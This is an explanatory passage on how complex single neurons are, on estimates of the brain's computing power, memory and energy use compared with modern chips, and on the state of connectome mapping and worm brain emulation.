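They also examined a branch with nine synapses on a simulated mouse neuron. The voltage at the cell body rose higher when spikes arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body than when they arrived in the opposite order. A point neuron with nine equal synapses would respond identically to both orders. But four hidden units were enough to imitate the branch, predicting the peak voltage for shuffled orders with a correlation of 0.99.

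All this work used a computer model of a cell as its target. A direct test would require recording every input to a living cortical neuron together with its output, which nobody has done. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay cautions that the study compares a model with a model. A real neuron could be more complicated than the simulated one. It might also receive more orderly input than random spikes, in which case a simpler model could predict its output well enough.

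### Human dendrites

Recordings from human tissue show that dendrites can do something a standard artificial unit cannot. Albert Gidon and colleagues, in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), recorded from slices of human cortex and found a new kind of spike in the dendrites. Unlike ordinary spikes, which are all or nothing, these were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew stronger. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the spikes continued when the researchers blocked sodium and stopped when they blocked calcium.

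A response like this can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One input alone produces a large spike, while both together overshoot and produce a small one. A single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can't do this. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold so that either input alone could turn the unit on, and the threshold can't be below zero, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. The sum of the two weights would then also exceed the threshold, so the unit would wrongly turn on when both inputs are on.

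The exclusive-or result came from simulations based on the recordings, and nobody has yet seen a person's neuron use it to solve a problem. Matthew Larkum, who led the work, said in a news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, or about how they operate when the whole brain is active. Three artificial units can compute exclusive-or, so the result shows that a neuron can do more than one unit, but not that it can do the work of a thousand.

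Later studies compared human cells with rat cells. Human pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, from the same university as Beniaguev, tested whether this makes human cells harder to imitate. They trained networks of the same size on 12 rat and 12 human cell models and turned each network's AUC into an index:

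index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1, so a higher index means the cell is harder to predict. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the Hugging Face page where the team shares the networks, lists values from 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells and from 0.31 to 0.43 for the human ones. The team's 2024 preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the NMDA receptors.

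Fairly small networks also did well. With three layers of 128 units, they reached an AUC of about 0.993 even for the human cell that was hardest to predict. Judging by their names, the cell models had passive dendrites, with no local spikes of the kind Gidon found, so the study probably understates the complexity of human cells. It supports the claim that human neurons are harder to predict than rat neurons, but it does not show that either needs seven layers.

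### Is one neuron worth a thousand artificial ones?

Quanta Magazine reported that most of the successful networks in the Beniaguev study used about 1,000 artificial neurons. Michael London, one of the researchers, told the magazine that this doesn't make a biological neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. Without that ratio, the figure doesn't show that brains are a thousand times harder to match than a count of their neurons suggests.

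Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because training may have missed a much smaller network that does equally well and they tried only two broad designs. They released their data so that others could look for something simpler.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that keeps a small set of "memory units", numbers that decay over time much as the voltage does in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the new inputs and the current memories to calculate how much to change each memory. The memories then determine the chance of a spike. Another version first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, so the small network receives 45 branch totals instead of 1,278 separate inputs.

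They trained these models on the Beniaguev data and compared them with other designs:

| Model fitted to the same simulated cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron without branches | about 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| Temporally convolutional network | about 10 million | about 0.991 |

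The smallest successful model has about four parameters for each of the cell's 1,278 inputs, compared with one for the point neuron and nearly 8,000 for the convolutional network. This suggests that a simulated pyramidal cell is closer to four times than a thousand times as complicated as a point neuron with the same inputs.

The smallest version of the model relies on information about which synapses are neighbours on the dendrite, and it did worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored this information. The model still needed between 10 and 20 memory units and a nonlinear way of combining inputs, so the cell does more than a point neuron. But Spieler and colleagues suspect that the point neuron stayed below its spiking threshold throughout, so its poor score may partly reflect how they fitted it.

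Counting parameters also overstates how much a builder would need to store. In Beniaguev's account, learning changes only the synapses that feed the first layer, while the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed physics. Many cells of one type could therefore share most of the deeper layers' weights. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* takes a step towards this by training one fast model to stand in for all the modelled human neurons of a given type. A computer would still have to do the arithmetic for each cell separately.

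### From one cell to 86 billion

A network with 5,329 parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, every millisecond, or about 10⁷ operations per second. A network with ten million parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. The figures below assume that every neuron in the brain requires the same amount of computation.

| Model used for every neuron | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, 86 billion neurons |
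|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, smallest version | 10⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compartmental model with active dendrites | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |
| Temporally convolutional network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about four million. Most of Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 range for the whole brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, is nearer the top row. The point-neuron figure leaves out the synapses, which would add about 10¹⁴ operations a second if each of 100 trillion synapses received one spike a second. The figure for the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron may be several times too low for a cell with 10,000 synapses, because the simulated cell had only 1,278 separate inputs.

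Beniaguev and colleagues found the convolutional network several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model it imitates, even though it needs at least as much arithmetic. This is probably because graphics processors are extremely good at the large, regular multiplications in such networks and much worse at solving thousands of linked equations in tiny time steps. A count of operations is therefore only a rough guide to how long a simulation takes.

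The larger totals are probably also too high because they are based on layer 5 pyramidal cells, which are more complex than most neurons. ELSC's *Paper of the Month* (2021), from the brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, describes these cells as among the largest and most complex in the neocortex. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, tiny neurons with only a handful of inputs each. Applying the convolutional network to the cortex alone would reduce its total from 2 × 10²¹ to about 3 × 10²⁰.

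### Whether the detail matters

Even an exact figure for the computation needed to copy a neuron would not show how much is needed to perform the neuron's function. Simulating the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator while it adds two numbers would take millions of operations, but a computer can add them in one. Some of what a dendrite does may likewise be a side effect of how cells work.

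One way to find out is to see how much of the activity in real brains a simple model explains. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, did this with recordings from several brain regions and species. His model predicts whether a neuron is active from the separate influence of each of the other neurons, with no allowance for special combinations. This makes it equivalent to an artificial unit whose output is a probability:

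P(active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Models of this kind explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity. Lynn concludes that simple artificial models describe most neurons, despite their intricate biophysics.

This does not contradict the Beniaguev result, because Lynn predicted each neuron's activity from that of other recorded neurons, while Beniaguev and colleagues predicted exact spike times from the input to every synapse on the cell. A neuron could depend on NMDA receptors for the precise timing of its spikes and still look like a simple unit in recordings of which neurons are active together. Lynn's simple models leave out something important if millisecond timing matters to the brain, but if it mostly doesn't, the detailed fits are more accurate than necessary.

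*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) also suggests that much of the anatomy can be simplified. It replaced the whole dendritic tree in a detailed model of a cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with one compartment and a small neural network. This combination closely matched the voltage at the cell body, and did so better than a single compartment with adjustable settings. The dendrites affected the result, but their effect could be reproduced without simulating them segment by segment.

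Results from Beniaguev's university point the other way. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) used a neural network that imitates the detailed rat cell model to adjust the strengths and positions of the cell's synapses. After training, a single simulated cell could classify images and sounds much better than a point neuron. It could also tell whether an odd or even number of ten inputs were on (ten-bit parity). Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the nonlinear channels or collapsed the dendrites.

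This is good evidence about what a pyramidal cell could do with well-chosen synapses. Synapses in a real brain may not be as well chosen, because the training relied on backpropagation through an artificial copy of the cell, and a living neuron has no such copy.

Some researchers hope richer units would improve AI. BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), a statement about the Aizenbud study from a charity that supports the Hebrew University, suggests the study may inspire AI built from units that are "computationally deep". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage.

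Spieler and colleagues tested a larger version of their neuron on Pathfinder-X, a task in which a program receives a picture one pixel at a time, about 16,000 in all, and must say whether a path connects two dots. The single neuron was right 77% of the time, while a standard transformer failed to learn the task. Mega, a network with several layers of simpler units and about six times as many parameters, was right 98% of the time. Complicated units can evidently help, but enough simple ones in a suitable arrangement can do better.

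The complexity of neurons, like their chemistry, therefore matters less for trained networks than for copies of brains. If brains use dendrites to do something useful, training may find another way to do it. But if someone's memory of a face depends on which synapses are next to each other on a dendrite, a copy made of point neurons would lose that memory.

The fitted networks also do not model how synapses change with experience, because the synapses in the Beniaguev simulations kept the same strength throughout. Anyone who built a brain from these networks would have to add rules for those changes. Without them, the brain could not form lasting memories through its synapses.

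## How much computing power and energy a whole brain uses

"The computing power of the brain" can mean either the computation a machine needs to perform the same tasks as a brain or the computation it needs to emulate a particular person's brain. Emulation usually takes far more, because it has to keep much of the biological detail that a machine performing the same tasks can skip. Many published figures don't make clear which of the two they describe.

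Researchers usually give both amounts in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation.

### Enough computation to do the brain's work

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) looked for an amount of computation that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that they may not have been representative and that his selection may have favoured low figures.

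He compares the problem to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. Likewise, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but not that every machine would need that much.

His main method is to add up the computation it would take to model the signals that cells send to each other. A chemical process inside a cell affects what a person does only if it eventually changes those signals, so a model can summarise or omit the processes that don't. For spikes arriving at synapses, the sum is

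FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

Carlsmith uses these values:

- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses
- 0.1 to 1 spikes per second
- 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike.

The lowest values give 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Values near the middle, such as 3 × 10¹⁴, 0.3 and 10, give about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

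Several earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per neuron per second, which Carlsmith thinks is much too high because spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does. Electrode recordings may also overstate firing rates, since researchers more easily notice cells that fire a lot.

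The minimum of one FLOP per spike is the single addition that a simple point neuron makes when a spike arrives. The extra factor of 100 covers complications. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allowed at least 40 FLOPs to model how the current at a synapse rises and fades after each spike.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this. The upper figure is enough for a Hodgkin–Huxley model with one compartment. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

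He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He makes a similar argument about signals other than ordinary spikes. Neuromodulators, for example, may matter a great deal to behaviour, but they act so slowly that a program would not need to update their concentrations thousands of times a second.

The range would be too low if the brain relied on very precise timing or elaborate computation in its dendrites, and too high if neurons were so noisy and redundant that a model could treat whole groups of them as one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, though he calls all the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations.

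### Scaling up from the eye

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a part whose job computers can already do and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took its job to be detecting edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

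10⁶ points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Carlsmith points out that, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. They still don't reproduce everything the retina does, though they may also use more computation than necessary.

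The scaling is also uncertain, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and scaling up the figures from the artificial networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Together these estimates span a factor of 100 million, so they are weak evidence for any particular number.

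In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith (2020) applies the same approach to the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOPs to classify a picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and people use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity for this task, the whole brain would come to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", because nobody knows how much of the visual cortex is used to recognise objects at any moment.

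### Limits from physics and communication

Physics offers a possible ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

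A computer that erased eight bits per operation could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s on the same power. But a brain need not work by anything like FLOPs, and in theory a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, so the principle alone doesn't rule out a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith still thinks a higher requirement is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the brain's energy use leaves a wide margin.

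The last method, used in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, starts from communication speed, measured by how quickly a computer can follow links in a large random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Eight supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link followed per second, which would put the brain at roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers chose the balance between arithmetic and communication in those supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for a brain to share it.

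Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgement, and he gives most weight to the count of signals between cells. AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, but cautions that some don't look credible and that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

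### Enough computation to copy a brain

For emulation, the best-known figures come from the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated what a human brain would require at different levels of detail:

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
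| Electrophysiology | voltages and channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| Metabolism | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ petabytes |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking network and metabolism. Attendees may be more optimistic than most neuroscientists, and even their answers span a factor of ten million.

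Some of the arithmetic is doubtful. Carlsmith notes that the spiking row should come to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, because the program does 10 operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections, a thousand times a second. The electrophysiology row looks ten times too high. The stated requirement is 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s, but Sandberg and Bostrom count those operations every tenth of a millisecond. These errors are small compared with the gaps between the levels.

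The roadmap's figure for a spiking network is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵. Most of the gap comes from how they count. The roadmap's program updates every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts only the spikes, and a typical synapse receives at most about one a second. Much of the apparent disagreement about the brain is therefore about the program's efficiency.

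Zanichelli and colleagues give newer figures of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. The low end is for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the high end is for neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Both require much more computation than updating a point neuron's voltage alone, because much of the computation is for the synapses.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
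| Neurons | about 70 million | 86 billion |
| FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

The figures in the human column are the mouse figures per neuron multiplied by 86 billion. They would be too low if human neurons have more synapses or need more compartments than mouse neurons, which is quite likely for the large cells of the cortex.

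Like the networks fitted to single neurons, these emulations could not form lasting memories. They also leave out neuromodulators and glial cells. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and the computing power required would rise in proportion.

### Chips, supercomputers and data centres

Machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s are now common. The first version of xAI's Colossus data centre had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

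El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, does about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This figure understates its speed relative to the AI chips, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while the chip figures are for 16-bit numbers, which take less computation. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough for a synapse.

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment used 2 kilowatts, the site could power about 470,000 chips. At the speed of a Blackwell Ultra, they would do about 10²¹ FLOP/s in total. This rough estimate of the site's computing capacity is probably within a factor of a few of the true figure.

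On arithmetic alone, a single chip reaches Carlsmith's central figure. El Capitan exceeds the newer estimates for a simple human emulation, and the largest data centre roughly matches the corrected figure for electrophysiology. An emulation that included metabolism would need about 10,000 such data centres.

### Memory and the links between chips

Carlsmith's figures assume that the machine has all the memory and communication it needs, but a single chip has too little memory. Storing the strengths of a hundred trillion synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 350 of them would be needed to store the strengths, even if one could do all the arithmetic.

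The mismatch is even larger for emulation. The upper estimate for emulating a human brain, 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would require about 140 Blackwell Ultras running at full speed, but the emulation's 2.6 petabytes of memory would fill about 9,000 of them.

A Blackwell Ultra can read about 8 terabytes of memory a second, so reading its whole memory once takes 36 milliseconds. Simulations usually update every neuron and synapse once per tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. If every update required reading the whole memory, the simulation would run 360 times slower than a real brain, however fast the chip did the arithmetic.

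Communication between chips also slows the simulation. Neurons on one chip have synapses with neurons on many others, so a chip can't simulate far ahead until the latest spikes from the others have arrived. A 2020 analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found that memory bandwidth and message delays between chips limited every kind of neuron simulation it covered, from point neurons to models with many compartments.

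Computers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory and the speed at which they move data. Every two years over the past two decades, peak speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, these rates give increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. El Capitan has 42,400 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

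Programmers can sometimes avoid storing the connections. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a small cluster by regenerating random connections each time they were used. Simulating one second took 50 days. Even on a faster machine, this method would not work for an emulation, because no formula will generate the connections in a particular person's brain.

At the 14 bytes per compartment given in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, a brain model with 10¹⁵ Hodgkin–Huxley compartments needs 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits of memory, or 14 petabytes. That is less than three times El Capitan's memory. An appendix to the roadmap gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for the same model, which makes the problem look impossible but doesn't match the 14 bytes per compartment. The appendix figure is widely repeated, and Zanichelli and colleagues quote it as the top of the range.

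Programs can also save work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach reduces computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, and it reduces traffic between chips. Most of the saving comes from the synapses, because the neuron itself still receives spikes very often. With 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, it gets a spike every tenth of a millisecond on average, so the program must update it about as often as before. The approach suits simple point neurons better than Hodgkin–Huxley models, whose voltages and channels keep changing between spikes.

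### Energy

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains at 20 watts each. A Blackwell Ultra uses up to 1,400 watts. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, enough for 1.5 million brains, and the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 would be enough for 47 million.

Comparing the efficiency of a brain and a chip also requires knowing how much useful work each does. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. A Blackwell Ultra at full speed does about 1.8 × 10¹², so the brain would be about 28 times as efficient. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would be about 2,800 times as efficient, but at the bottom, 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip would already be more efficient. The popular claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers therefore depends on uncertain estimates of how much computation the brain does.

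The claim is much more likely to be true of emulation. The 4,500 to 9,000 chips needed to hold a simple emulation of a human brain would draw between 6 and 13 megawatts at full power, or 300,000 to 600,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Chips that spend most of their time waiting for data would draw less, but still far more than the brain.

Brain-inspired chips are designed to come closer to the brain's energy efficiency. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, since moving data around a conventional chip takes a lot of energy, and they do most of their work only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and typically used about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point system, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel.

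These chips do save energy on tasks that suit them. A TrueNorth chip could pick out cars and pedestrians in video on less power than a small light bulb. But scaled up to 100 trillion synapses, they would use far more power than a brain. That many synapses would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, which would use about 27 kilowatts before counting the links between them. It would take about 780 Hala Points, which would use up to 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times as much as a brain. Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than real time, and allowing for this would bring the ratio down to about 5,000.

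The artificial synapses are also far simpler than real ones, so even these figures overstate how well the chips compare with the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add that event-driven designs lose much of their advantage in large, densely connected networks with a lot of activity, because the machine has to track so many spikes. Nearly all leading AI models still run on graphics processors and other conventional AI chips. Brain-inspired hardware might eventually reduce the energy needed to run a synthetic brain, but it has not yet done so for any system that comes close to human abilities.

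### Whether enough hardware gives a human-level machine

Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in May 2008. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, that was enough arithmetic to match a human brain, but nobody knew how to program the machine to hold a conversation. Either 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low an estimate or, more likely, computing power was not the main thing missing. This counts against the claim, made by some people, that human-level machines will follow once computers match the brain's computing power.

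Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known people to make such comparisons, both accepted that a machine would also need the right software. Today, developers mostly get that software by training, which takes much more computation than running the finished network once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

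If training a system that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took as much computation as running it for a billion seconds, a single H100 could run the system but would take about 32 years to train it. The first Colossus could in principle train it in under three hours. Nobody knows the true ratio of training computation to running computation per second for a human-level system, and it could be far higher. Developers would also need suitable data and a design that could learn from it.

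Hardware that matches the brain greatly weakens the objection that computers are not powerful enough to do what a brain does. To maintain it, a critic would need some reason to think the brain's work takes well over 10²¹ FLOP/s. Cheap hardware also makes the software easier to find, since thousands of research groups can now test ideas that only a national laboratory could have tested in 2008.

A machine doesn't have to match the brain's computing power to match its abilities. Evolution could only produce brains made of cells, within tight limits on size and energy, and only by modifying existing designs. Engineers may find ways to do some of the same work with much less computation.

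Emulation allows fewer such shortcuts. If a few compartments per neuron are enough, existing supercomputers have the speed and memory, and the main obstacles are the links between chips and missing data about the brain. If a copy also needs the chemistry inside each cell, no existing machine is nearly powerful enough.

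## From a wiring diagram to a working model of a brain

A computer with room for 100 trillion synapses can't emulate a brain without data from a real one, and collecting that data is most of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### From living tissue to a running model

Researchers start by recording what the neurons do while the animal is alive. To record large numbers of neurons, they usually use calcium imaging. The neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows into the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and a microscope films the glow. This can cover up to a million neurons at once, but usually at only 1 to 30 images a second, so spikes a few milliseconds apart blur together. Electrodes record the exact time of each spike, but typically from only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons. With optogenetics,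 researchers can also add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons and switch those neurons on or off with light to see how the others respond.

The next stage destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes merges two neurons or loses a branch, so people have to proofread the result. Proofreading the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

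A programmer can store the finished connectome as a table in which each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The table leaves out a lot that a simulation needs, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers work these out from the recordings, borrow them from studies of other cells, or guess.

Finally, the modellers run and test the model. They can check its predictions against recordings not used to build it, or connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. If the results don't match, the model is missing something, and they have to improve it or collect more data.

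### Cost, storage and coverage

Wiring diagrams have become much cheaper to produce. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

A mouse may soon be cheaper than that. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million would be enough, or about $1.40 per neuron. His estimate relies on three recent advances:

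- a polymer that swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that researchers can use light microscopes
- protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour
- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google that does much of the tracing and proofreading.

Nobody has yet used these methods to map a whole mouse brain, so the lower figure is still a projection. Even at $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, and human neurons are often larger and harder to trace.

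The images also need a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a worm take up 4 to 12 terabytes. Those of a mouse brain take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much as the mouse brain. The best AI compression methods shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the human total to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes.

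Recording activity is harder than mapping wiring, and the gap is widest in large brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about half | complete, in several animals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | tens of thousands | complete, in both sexes |
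| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1% | about 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | less than a millionth | less than a millionth |

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as "whole brain" if it covers at least 90% of the neurons, and nobody has reached that in any animal. The high figures for the worm and the fish also come from calcium imaging, which is too slow to pick out individual spikes in many neurons.

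### The worm

John White and colleagues published the first connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the job, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combines parts of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male.

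This matters because worms are less alike than researchers once assumed. Later connectomes showed that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour.

Forty years after the first map, there is still no faithful model of the worm. In an essay in Asterisk magazine, a researcher who is trying to build one mainly blames the lack of information about how the connections work. For decades, the only good way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was patch clamping, which involves attaching a tiny electrode to the cell. With effort, researchers can do this to about three neurons at once, and in worms they have to dissect the animal and hold it still.

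Early modellers made up for missing measurements by choosing values that produced the right behaviour. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University had a map of a worm's neurons but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that made a simulated worm react to a poke on the head as a real worm would. The simulated worm did little else, and many other sets of values might have reproduced that reaction equally well but got other behaviour wrong.

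OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, built a detailed simulation of the worm's body and software for modelling its neurons at several levels of detail. Its modellers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer others from data on other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet find food or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back.

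A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), has this feedback. It divides each of 136 neurons into segments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. But the team had electrical recordings for only five representative neurons and based the others on them. They also used an optimiser to find synaptic properties that would reproduce the correlations seen in calcium imaging, so the model could match the worm's activity even if its synapses are wrong.

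A map of synapses also misses many of the signals between the worm's neurons. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and affect distant cells. One team activated individual neurons in living worms and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the team would expect from the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

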